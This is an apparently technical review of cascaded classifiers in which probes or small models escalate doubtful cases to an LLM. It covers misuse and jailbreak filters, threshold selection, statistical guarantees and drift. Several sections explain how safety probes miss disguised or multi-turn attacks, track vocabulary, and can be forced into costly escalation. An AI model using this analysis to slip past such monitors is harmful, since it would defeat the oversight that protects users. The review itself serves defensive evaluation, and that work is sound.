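The published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. For the averaging probe, a weight of 2 gives the published 6.2%, while a weight of 5 gives 12.3%. With the stated weights, the redesigned probe's error would be 4.2% and Flash's 3.1%, so Flash's lead over the probe would nearly double.

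#### Adding the LLM

The hybrid uses the redesigned probe and sends Flash only the requests whose scores fall between the two thresholds. The researchers report that it had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, escalated about 8% of requests, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The lower error is plausible because, in the table, Flash misses about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the probe, while the probe misses fewer known jailbreaks and flags fewer harmless security questions.

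The gain in accuracy is uncertain, though. Most of the error bars overlap, partly because probes trained from different random starting points vary a lot. The researchers also chose the best thresholds on the test data, which favours the hybrid, as the threshold search did in the emotion-recognition study.

The escalation rate is also unclear. Sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, assuming the escalated requests are of average length, but the reported cost is a fiftieth. An appendix gives an escalation rate of about 3% for the same setting, which is closer to the reported cost. The saving is large at either rate.

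Using a more capable LLM as the second stage did not improve the hybrid. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash, but it missed more attacks on all five sets, and hybrids with Flash had lower error at every cost.

### Three ways to trigger the second stage

Anthropic built a similar filter for weapons-related requests, and a 2025 study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested the idea on conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. The three systems differ in which cases they escalate and in how much the LLM's output affects the final decision.

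| | Gemini filter | Anthropic's filter | High-stakes monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates | scores between two thresholds | every score above one threshold | the cases closest to the median score |
| Share escalated | about 8% (or 3%) | about 5.5% | fixed in advance, 10% to 100% |
| Final decision on escalated cases | the LLM's | 55% probe, 45% LLM | average of both scores |
| Cost | about 1/50 of the LLM on everything | about 1/40 of an earlier LLM filter | 1/2 to 1/3 of the LLM for equal performance |
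| Refusals | not reported for live traffic | 0.05% of live traffic | not measured |

#### Anthropic's filter

With two thresholds, the probe blocks the highest-scoring requests on its own, including harmless ones, without the large model checking them. Anthropic's design has no upper threshold, so the probe never refuses an exchange on its own, though it can clear one.

The version that Cunningham and colleagues describe protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM. It reads the reply together with the request, because a reply written in agreed code words can look harmless without the request that set up the code. The system then combines the two raw scores, which are positive for harm:

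```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

If the cut-off were 0, a probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −3 would give a combined score of 0.85, and the system would refuse a request that the classifier alone would have allowed. The system combines the scores because the probe and classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe's ranking agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, and the probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for that comparison using the test data, but equal weights worked almost as well.

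They built the system in stages, so we can see what each change contributed. The original design used separate classifiers for requests and replies. The exchange classifier replaced both and reads the whole conversation. The first two-stage version put a smaller LLM in front of it, and the final version replaced that LLM with a probe.

| System | Compute, original design = 100 | Live traffic refused | Serious breaches found | Attempts |
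|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small LLM, then larger LLM | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and LLM | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Most of the final saving comes from replacing the smaller LLM in the first stage with a probe. The smaller LLM cost about a third as much as the larger one and ran on all traffic, while the larger one ran on about 10%. Relative to running the larger model on everything, the total cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With a nearly free probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic, the cost falls to about 0.055, or one eighth of 0.43, which matches the measured saving.

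Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the first system, published in 2025. The probe did not cause that drop. The researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The probe cut compute by a factor of eight while keeping refusals low. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges it escalated were refused. The 0.05% includes any justified refusals, so the rate for harmless requests can't be higher than that.

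The last two columns come from paid testers who tried to break each system. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system had the lowest rate, with one serious breach in 198,000 attempts. At the previous version's rate, that many attempts would have produced only about 1.7 breaches, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. It suggests that the final system, which is much cheaper, is not dramatically worse. Expert testers outside the paid programme found attacks on the previous version that worked across the forbidden questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

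#### The high-stakes monitor

The 2025 study trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations that GPT-4o wrote, and tested them on six outside datasets. The task was to detect high-stakes conversations, which is broader than detecting misuse because they include requests for medical advice as well as signs of intended harm.

The gate ranks all conversations by probe score and sends a fixed share, those nearest the median, to an LLM. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as sending all of them. The hybrid performed almost as well as the strongest LLM in the study, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, and used much less compute.

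This rule, which escalates the conversations ranked closest to the median, probably wouldn't work in a live misuse filter without changes. Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. If only 1% of traffic were high-stakes, the median conversation would be harmless, and the doubtful cases would be near the top of the ranking. With 40% escalated, the gate would send the LLM the 30th to 70th percentiles and leave the doubtful cases to the probe.

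The researchers did not measure refusals, because they intended the probe to trigger further checks, not block users. Its results show why it shouldn't block them. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best LLM caught 55%. The probe also reacted to single words. It flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

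### When the probe is the better judge

All three designs assume that the LLM can improve on the probe's doubtful decisions. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues reported a case where a probe did better. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running memory at each token, so its score also reflects earlier messages. They trained it on more than a million labeled segments of long sessions in which an AI agent used software tools.

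Thresholds were set so that each method flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, and Kimi K3, an LLM prompted to judge each segment, caught 72.7%. A hybrid that let Kimi K3 make the final decision on escalated segments could therefore miss attacks that the probe alone would have caught.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe. The training and test labels both came from an LLM-based procedure that made several calls per segment, so the probe had learned the labelling tendencies of the procedure used to grade it. Kimi K3 had a written policy and one call per segment.

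Three LLMs raised fewer false alarms than the probe across 3,217 harmless coding sessions, flagging between 0% and 0.09% of them compared with the probe's 0.56%. However, the LLMs judged whole sessions, while the probe scored every token. On single requests about attack techniques, all three LLMs were also better at separating harmful from harmless requests at low false-alarm rates. These results suggest using the LLM mainly to clear the probe's false alarms, and combining the scores when the probe is very sure of harm, as Anthropic's formula does.

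Alfano and colleagues also measured how a probe affects a working system, where calling it "almost free" is slightly optimistic. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same processors as the main model cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor, in addition to the four that ran the model, reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

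### Harmful requests that the probe passes

*Before the Last Token* (2026) describes confident errors in a system where a probe decides whether to activate a second safeguard. The probes detected 96% to 100% of directly worded harmful requests from two standard collections but missed a substantial share of disguised ones, so the second safeguard never ran on those they missed.

In the Gemini results, the redesigned probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, and Flash alone missed 13.5%. Suppose half of the probe's misses fell in the middle band, Flash caught those at its usual rate, and Flash never cleared an attack that the probe had scored as suspicious. The hybrid would still miss about 15%, slightly more than Flash alone. The researchers don't report how many of the misses were in the band, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

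Probes may miss disguised requests because they partly track vocabulary. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. However, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested activation monitors on reworded prompts. A simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmful prompts better than Latent Guard, an established activation monitor, in every model tested. Tracking vocabulary also causes false alarms. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

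Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured both errors with 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software instead of spreading it. Schwarz trained probes for five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests. The probes separated the two almost perfectly on those collections (AUROC of at least 0.996), but their AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs.

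With thresholds carried over from the broad collections, these probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. Other types of probe, trained on the same data, flagged fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Both kinds are poor standalone filters. In a hybrid that escalates every alarm, the over-cautious probes are a much better first stage, because the LLM can clear a false alarm but never receives an attack that the probe missed. But nearly all security-related traffic would then reach the LLM. Even the LLM may lack the information to decide, since Schwarz points out that a request's text can't prove that the user has permission to do the work.

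A filter without a separate LLM can miss attacks in the same way. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends a probe with terms that capture interactions between activations, and computes them only for ambiguous prompts. This performed about as well as computing every term, with little more computation than a simple probe.

Gates can also fail by escalating inputs unnecessarily, and *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed that users can deliberately cause this at the provider's expense.

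Two choices reduce the number of confident misses. The first is to set the threshold by how many known attacks it catches, not by how unsure the probe is. In their earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the smaller LLM's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks that testers had recorded. The second is to keep scoring while the model writes its reply, as their final system does. A disguised request may look harmless when it arrives, but the probe can still flag it once the reply starts to contain dangerous details.

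## How is the threshold set, and how long does it stay valid?

Engineers set the threshold by running both models on a few hundred labeled inputs and comparing the results at many cut-offs. The threshold stays valid only while the inputs, the correct labels and both models stay roughly the same, and a change in any of them may not be obvious.

### The usual procedure

1. Label a random sample of recent inputs and run both models on all of them, recording the small model's label and confidence and the LLM's label.
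2. For each candidate threshold, work out from these records which inputs the gate would escalate, how many final labels would be right, and what the calls would cost. This needs no further model calls.
3. Plot accuracy against cost, with one point for each threshold.
4. Pick the cheapest point that meets an accuracy target, or the most accurate one within a budget.
5. Measure accuracy at that threshold on labeled inputs that played no part in the choice. The best of many thresholds on one sample owes part of its lead to luck.

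In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) applied these steps to 75,000 labeled searches from a photo-management system, where the models had to pick out details such as the camera and the lens. Kotte used 22,500 searches to calibrate the confidence score, 15,000 to choose the threshold and 37,500 to test it. The small model (4 billion parameters) had an F1 of 0.847. The large model (12 billion) had an F1 of 0.932 and cost 3.02 times as much per search. The lowest-cost threshold that met an F1 target of 0.91 brought the average cost to 2.08 times the small model's, which Kotte reports as a 31% saving over the large model alone.

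That saving is overstated. For an escalated search, Kotte's formula includes only the large model's cost, although the small model has to run first to produce the score. The reported costs imply that the gate escalated about 53% of searches. Adding the small model's cost for those searches raises the average cost to about 2.6 and cuts the saving to about 13%.

The last gains in quality can be expensive. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that divides business queries among four models, from DistilBERT to GPT-4-Turbo. Making the required quality 10% stricter raised average quality from 97.1% to 98.4% of GPT-4-Turbo's, but almost doubled the cost, from 16% to 31% of GPT-4-Turbo's.

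A threshold is meaningful only for the model and task on which it was fitted. In Burleigh's grading study, the best thresholds for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano were almost the same, 0.77 and 0.80, but Haiku escalated 7% of decisions and GPT-5.4 nano escalated 47%. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) set thresholds on school science questions to keep the error rate at 20% or less, then applied them to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

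### When some errors cost more than others

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the small model's label is right, *q* the chance that the LLM would be right on the same input, *k* the price of an LLM call and *C* the cost of a wrong label. Keeping the label costs (1 − p)C on average, and escalating costs (1 − q)C + k. Escalation is worthwhile when:

```
p < q − k / C
```

Suppose the LLM would be right on 85% of the mattress shop's doubtful messages, and each call costs half a cent. If a wrong label costs the shop 5 cents because the customer has to rephrase the message, the best threshold is 0.85 − 0.5/5, or 0.75. If a wrong label sends out a $20 cover by mistake, the best threshold is just under 0.85. Costlier errors raise the threshold, but never above *q* (here 0.85), because above that point the small model is more likely to be right than the LLM.

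The best threshold therefore also depends on the second model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Jev, the commercial decision model, to choose the better of two answers, and passed the cases Jev was unsure about to an LLM. On the same labeled pairs, the selected threshold ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 depending only on the choice of LLM. An engineer who replaces the LLM should repeat the whole procedure, even if the small model has not changed.

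The same reasoning gives the two thresholds of a yes/no filter. If the second stage is always right, they are:

```
t₀ = cost of escalating / cost of a miss
t₁ = 1 − cost of escalating / cost of a false alarm
```

If escalating costs 1 unit, a false alarm 5 and a missed attack 100, the filter should clear requests with an attack probability below 0.01, block those above 0.80 and escalate the rest. An escalation band of the same width centred on 0.5 would clear requests with a 10% chance of being an attack. If the second stage also makes mistakes, escalating is worth less and the band should be narrower.

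### How many labels are enough?

Udayagiri and colleagues simulated a company that starts with no labels. They drew a small random sample from each of their three emotion datasets, chose the threshold on it, and measured weighted F1 on the remaining utterances. They compared this score with the one from the threshold that was best on the full test set, and repeated this 200 times for each sample size.

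| Dataset | Labeled utterances | Median loss against the best threshold (points) | Loss exceeded in one run in ten (points) | Runs in which the hybrid beat both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 50 | 0.61 | 2.83 | 80% |
| IEMOCAP | 200 | 0.61 | 2.94 | 87% |
| IEMOCAP | 500 | 0.44 | 1.23 | 98% |
| MELD | 50 | 0.42 | 5.11 | 64% |
| MELD | 200 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 88% |
| MELD | 500 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 92% |
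| CMU-MOSI | 50 | 0.58 | 3.33 | 69% |
| CMU-MOSI | 200 | 0.57 | 1.84 | 76% |
| CMU-MOSI | 500 | 0.00 | 2.31 | 64% |

With 200 labels, the typical loss was 0.3 to 0.6 points. Even 50 labels did about as well in the median run, because a wide range of thresholds gave nearly the same F1. Extra labels mainly make large losses less likely. On IEMOCAP, one run in ten with 200 labels still lost more than 2.9 points, exceeding the hybrid's 2.5-point lead over the ensemble. The drop to 64% on CMU-MOSI comes from the small test set, since a sample of 500 leaves only 186 utterances for the comparison.

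The simulation is optimistic in one respect, because the labeled sample and the remaining utterances came from the same test set, whereas a company's future messages may differ from the ones it labels today.

Two hundred labels can also be too few when several thresholds look equally good. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) studies a hybrid that checks whether claims match their sources, using 495 labeled claims. In 1,000 repeated fits on parts of that data, the procedure picked a threshold of 0.80 in 669 cases and the highest available threshold in 253. The 0.80 threshold escalates 17.2% of claims and the highest escalates 64.8%, so chance differences in the sample can make the LLM bill nearly four times as high.

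More labels do not help if the threshold is chosen using average accuracy over easy and hard cases. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a rule that used measured accuracy without adjustment lost more than two points against the LLM alone in 40–50% of draws, whatever the sample size. Most of the sample came from an easy benchmark where a lenient threshold was safe, but the same threshold let through errors on a harder benchmark. Using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy reduced the share of draws with losses that large to about 5% with 96 or 192 labels. Also setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to 0.6% with 96 labels.

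The number of labels in the rarer class also matters. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) fitted thresholds for detecting misbehaviour by AI systems on 31 benchmarks. Fitting on ten labeled items recovered most of the possible gain, but the fitted threshold failed on 10 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks where it did no better than flagging everything had only 7 to 27 harmless items.

### What a guarantee promises

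Some methods choose a threshold and attach a statistical guarantee to it. They differ in what they limit.

#### A certificate for the kept cases

In certified selective prediction, the engineer chooses a maximum error rate for the cases the small model handles, such as 10%, and a confidence level, such as 95%. A threshold passes only if the labeled sample contains so few errors that a true error rate above 10% would be unlikely to produce them.

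Suppose the shop's small model keeps 200 labeled messages at some threshold. If its true error rate were 10%, the shop would expect 20 errors. The probability of 12 or fewer would be 3.2%, and the probability of 13 or fewer would be 5.7%. The threshold therefore passes with 12 errors and fails with 13, even though 13 errors in 200 is only 6.5%. With no errors, 29 kept messages are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047.

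Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the calculation has to correct for this. Shen divides the 5% risk by the number of thresholds tried. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the division by starting from a planned threshold, testing lower ones in order and stopping at the first failure.

Priye and colleagues also calculated how many labeled examples a system needs for an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate. Their example uses a 10% error limit and 95% confidence that all the certificates hold at the same time.

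| Separate certificates | True error rate | Kept examples needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

A shop that wanted a certificate for each of 50 intents would need a total of 22,500 kept and labeled messages. The gap between the true error rate and the limit matters far more than the number of certificates. A model whose true error rate is only just below the limit can almost never be certified.

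Shen's results show how often small samples fail to certify a threshold. Shen asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to state their confidence in words on two tasks, using 200 labeled questions for each pairing of model and task. Three of the 22 pairings could be certified at a 20% error limit, and none at 10%. The best pairing, Qwen2.5-14B on school science, kept 99.8% of the questions and was wrong on 8.1% of them. The same model could keep only 43.6% on TruthfulQA.

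*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) compared a certified threshold with ordinary tuning. Its router reads only the question and sends it to Mixtral 8x7B or GPT-4. The paper counts an error only when Mixtral is wrong and GPT-4 is right, a definition that also suits a hybrid. On school mathematics, with a 30% limit on the error rate, ordinary tuning sent 59.6% of the questions to Mixtral and had an error rate of 31.7%, while the certified threshold sent 36.7% and had an error rate of 28.0%. Ordinary tuning exceeded the limit by 1.7 points, which is about the size of chance variation for the roughly 670 questions involved, so the result shows how certification reduces Mixtral's share of questions more clearly than it shows the danger of ordinary tuning.

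#### A limit on the average loss

Conformal risk control limits an expected loss over all inputs. A simple loss is 1 when the small model keeps a wrong label and 0 otherwise. With *n* labeled examples, the method takes the lowest threshold for which

```
(wrong labels kept + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit
```

With 500 examples and a 5% limit on errors across all inputs, the gate may keep up to 24 wrong labels. If it keeps only half of the inputs, the error rate on those 250 cases could be as high as 9.6%. An engineer who reads the 5% as a limit on the error rate of the small model's kept answers would underestimate the possible rate by about half.

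Guo and colleagues say their thresholds carry this kind of guarantee, but their procedure does not provide it. They set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of uncertainty among the answers a model got right. This limits needless escalation to about 5% of right answers but puts no limit on the wrong answers the gate keeps. With an uninformative score, the gate would keep 95% of the wrong answers too. Their measurements are still useful. The share of queries with a kept answer below the required quality fell from 7.2% with 100 calibration examples to 5.8% with 250, 4.2% with 500 and 3.9% with 1,000.

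#### What the guarantees leave out

All these limits are averages, and Uddin and Bauer point out that the error rate on one subject can be well above the overall limit. The limits also cover only the messages the small model keeps. If it keeps 80% of messages and gets 10% of those wrong, and the LLM gets 30% of the rest wrong, the whole system is wrong on 14% of all messages.

The guarantees also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the labeled ones. This is certain only when all the inputs are available in advance. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a system for filtering a fixed collection of documents, draws its labeled sample from the documents it has to sort. A chatbot's labeled sample cannot include messages that users have not sent yet.

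### When the traffic changes

Priye and colleagues tested certified thresholds on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, after changing the data in controlled ways. They usually aimed for at least 90% of kept answers to be right. In their original evaluation data, 6.25% of requests were out of scope.

| Change | Response | Kept answers that were right | Share of requests kept |
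|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | none | 75.3% | not reported |
| 30% of requests out of scope | exact reweighting | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | estimated reweighting | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Some right answers become wrong (5% severity) | new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Some right answers become wrong (10% severity) | new labels | no threshold passed | 0% |

#### More out-of-scope messages

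Reweighting makes the old labeled sample resemble the new traffic. If out-of-scope requests rise from 6.25% to 30%, each labeled out-of-scope example counts 4.8 times (0.30 / 0.0625) and each other example about 0.75 times. Priye and colleagues instead matched the new mix by discarding examples at random. That would leave about 208 examples from a sample of 1,000, which helps explain why the certified gate kept so few requests.

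Exact reweighting requires the true new mix, which a company rarely knows. When Priye and colleagues estimated the mix with a classifier, the gate kept more requests but missed the 90% target. Per 100 requests, the exact version kept about 43 right answers and 3 wrong ones, while the estimated version kept about 60 and 9. The exact version is safer if the LLM handles the remaining requests well, but the estimated one may be better if LLM calls are expensive and errors do little harm.

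#### New right answers

The second kind of change is harder to repair. Priye and colleagues turned some of the classifier's confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. The same thing would happen if the mattress shop moved messages about broken zips from *warranty claim* to *spare parts*. Reweighting can't help, because the messages look the same as before.

New labels can reveal the problem, but changing the threshold cannot remove it, because the small model makes the new errors with high confidence. Raising the threshold therefore discards many right answers along with them. The remaining error rate is also close to the limit, where certifying a threshold takes an enormous sample. At 5% severity, the gate could keep only about half of the requests, and at 10% no threshold passed in any run. The shop would have to retrain the small model with the new rule.

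#### Late alarms

Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labeled 5% of the traffic and tested for changes at 40 points. For a change of 2.5% severity, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 requests only 11.3% of the time.

The cause is probably too few labels. Labeling 5% of 2,000 cases gives 100 labels, but a single test needs about 540 to have an 80% chance of telling a 7.5% error rate from a 5% one. A shop that checks 20 kept messages a day would need 27 days to collect 540 labels, and the small model would keep making the extra errors in the meantime.

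### Eight weeks in use

The RouteNLP pilot is one of the few published tests of such a system over time. A DistilBERT router assigned each query to one of four models, and the query moved up to the next model if the first one's answer was too uncertain. Guo and colleagues ran the pilot for eight weeks on about 5,000 queries a day in a company's customer-service division and recalibrated the thresholds every week.

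| | Simulation | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost reduction against GPT-4-Turbo on everything | 62% | 58% |
| Queries handled by DistilBERT | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| Queries handled by the most expensive model | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Queries with a kept answer below the required quality | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The simulation predicted the results fairly well. Real queries were somewhat harder than the benchmark's, so more of them needed the expensive models, but the share of kept answers that were poor stayed just under the 5% target.

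The savings are less certain. The paper's model prices and traffic shares imply that the pilot saved nearly 90%, and the main benchmark result is an 84% saving, so the 62% and 58% figures must use a different cost basis. Guo and colleagues also replaced GPT-4-Turbo with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for classification partway through. They describe the pilot as a shadow deployment on part of the traffic, without a randomised comparison, so they can't confidently attribute changes in quality to the system.

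Two experts graded 500 randomly chosen responses from the pilot. They rated 91.0% acceptable and 2.6% unacceptable, compared with 93.8% and 1.8% for the previous system. The increase in unacceptable responses is about four in 500 and could be due to chance. If it is real, it means 40 more unacceptable responses a day.

In separate tests, Guo and colleagues deliberately changed the data. The share of poor kept answers rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with a different mix of tasks, 6.8% with harder queries and 8.1% with queries from a different domain. Weekly recalibration kept up with the slow changes in the pilot, but they do not expect it to be enough where traffic changes faster.

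### Keeping the threshold valid

#### Auditing kept cases

It is most important to check the cases the small model keeps, because they never reach the LLM. In the pilot, customer complaints did not change significantly, so only the random audit showed the small drop in acceptable responses.

The sample that people label must include confident answers, because checking only those near the threshold would miss confident errors. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people label a case more often when an automatic check of it is likely to be wrong, but every case has some chance of selection. A labeled case that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times in the estimate, which keeps the result unbiased.

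Automatic checks can also reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose an LLM reviews 10,000 kept messages and marks 4% as wrong. People then review a random 300 of them and find an error rate 1.5 percentage points higher than the LLM found on the same 300. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 5.5%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applied this method to a small model answering multiple-choice questions. The method shortened the average time to an alarm and kept false alarms below the 15% limit. More accurate reviewing models gave tighter estimates.

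#### Watching the escalation rate

The escalation rate can be measured without labels, so a change shows up quickly. If a system handles 1,000 messages a day and escalates 20% of them, chance alone moves the daily rate by about 1.3 percentage points, so a fall to 15% would stand out within a day.

Guo and colleagues recommend an alert when the escalation rate rises by more than 10% of its usual value. A fall deserves an alert too, since escalation dropped along with accuracy in the test on gradually damaged photographs. Neither change identifies its own cause, as a rise might come from a new product and a fall from a week of easier messages. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists two open problems: telling real shifts from seasonal effects and noise, and linking a detected shift to its effect on results. A change in the rate is therefore a reason to label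 some messages and check accuracy, though accuracy may also have fallen when the rate is steady.

#### Recalibrating

Recalibration means repeating the five-step procedure on recent labels. Udayagiri and colleagues treat the first threshold as a starting point and suggest repeating the sweep as routine quality checks produce more labels. The right interval depends on how fast the traffic changes. Rokon and colleagues at Walmart refit their calibration curves quarterly, while the RouteNLP pilot did so weekly.

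A change in the LLM also calls for a new check, and the provider may not announce the change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites developers who reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had started to follow instructions differently without an announced update. It estimates that such changes go unnoticed for a day to several weeks because the system still returns well-formed answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of labeled items whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing or returning to the old version if results get much worse. Unannounced updates are a reason to rerun the set on a schedule too.

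#### Retraining the small model

Retraining can gain far more than moving the threshold, as it did on fake reviews, and the escalated cases can supply the training data. Guo and colleagues grouped similar escalated queries, chose the groups with the largest quality losses, and had the most expensive model answer them. They then fine-tuned the cheaper models on these answers, mixed with ordinary examples to preserve the models' older skills. After three rounds on the benchmark, the two cheapest models handled 81% of queries, up from 68%, and the cost fell by 21.7%. The same amount of randomly chosen training data cut the cost by 9.4%.

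They ran this loop only on benchmark data. The small models learn the large model's mistakes along with its right answers. Their own confident errors never enter the training data, so labels from the random audit should be added to it.

A retrained model also needs a new threshold, because its confidence may be scaled differently, as with the three DistilBERT training runs in the emotion-recognition study.

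#### Adding people as a third tier

Some inputs are too hard or too risky for the LLM as well, and the same cost rule applies to referring them to a person. If the person is nearly always right and costs *h* per case, a referral is worthwhile when the LLM's chance of error multiplied by *C* exceeds *h*. If a mistake costs $20 and a review costs $1, the shop should refer cases on which the LLM is less than 95% likely to be right.

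Calibration can change whether a case is passed on. In one of Shen's examples, Qwen2.5-14B stated 90% confidence in a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence. Calibration lowered this to 69.6%, just under the certified threshold of 70.2%, so the question would go to a person.

Fanconi and van der Schaar scored their three-tier system, which learns from the experts' answers as it runs, by a total of three terms:

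```
risk = P(wrong answer given) + λc × computing cost + λa × P(referral to an expert)
```

On three of four datasets, tested with 1,000 questions each, the system had a lower total risk than either model with expert referral. It showed no clear gain on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, probably because the confidence estimates were poor there.

The weights favour referring questions to experts. A referral counts as a tenth of a wrong answer, and under the paper's cost formula, a 200-token reply from the 8-billion-parameter model to a 200-token question counts almost the same, 0.096. Real experts cost far more than such a reply, so a real system would refer fewer cases. The system also learned its thresholds only from referred questions, which include none of the confident errors.

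Using cheaper models can take up more of experts' limited time. In the RouteNLP pilot, the share of queries passed to a human agent rose from 3.1% to 4.2%, or about 55 more queries a day. The 58% saving counts only the cost of running the models, not the agents' time.
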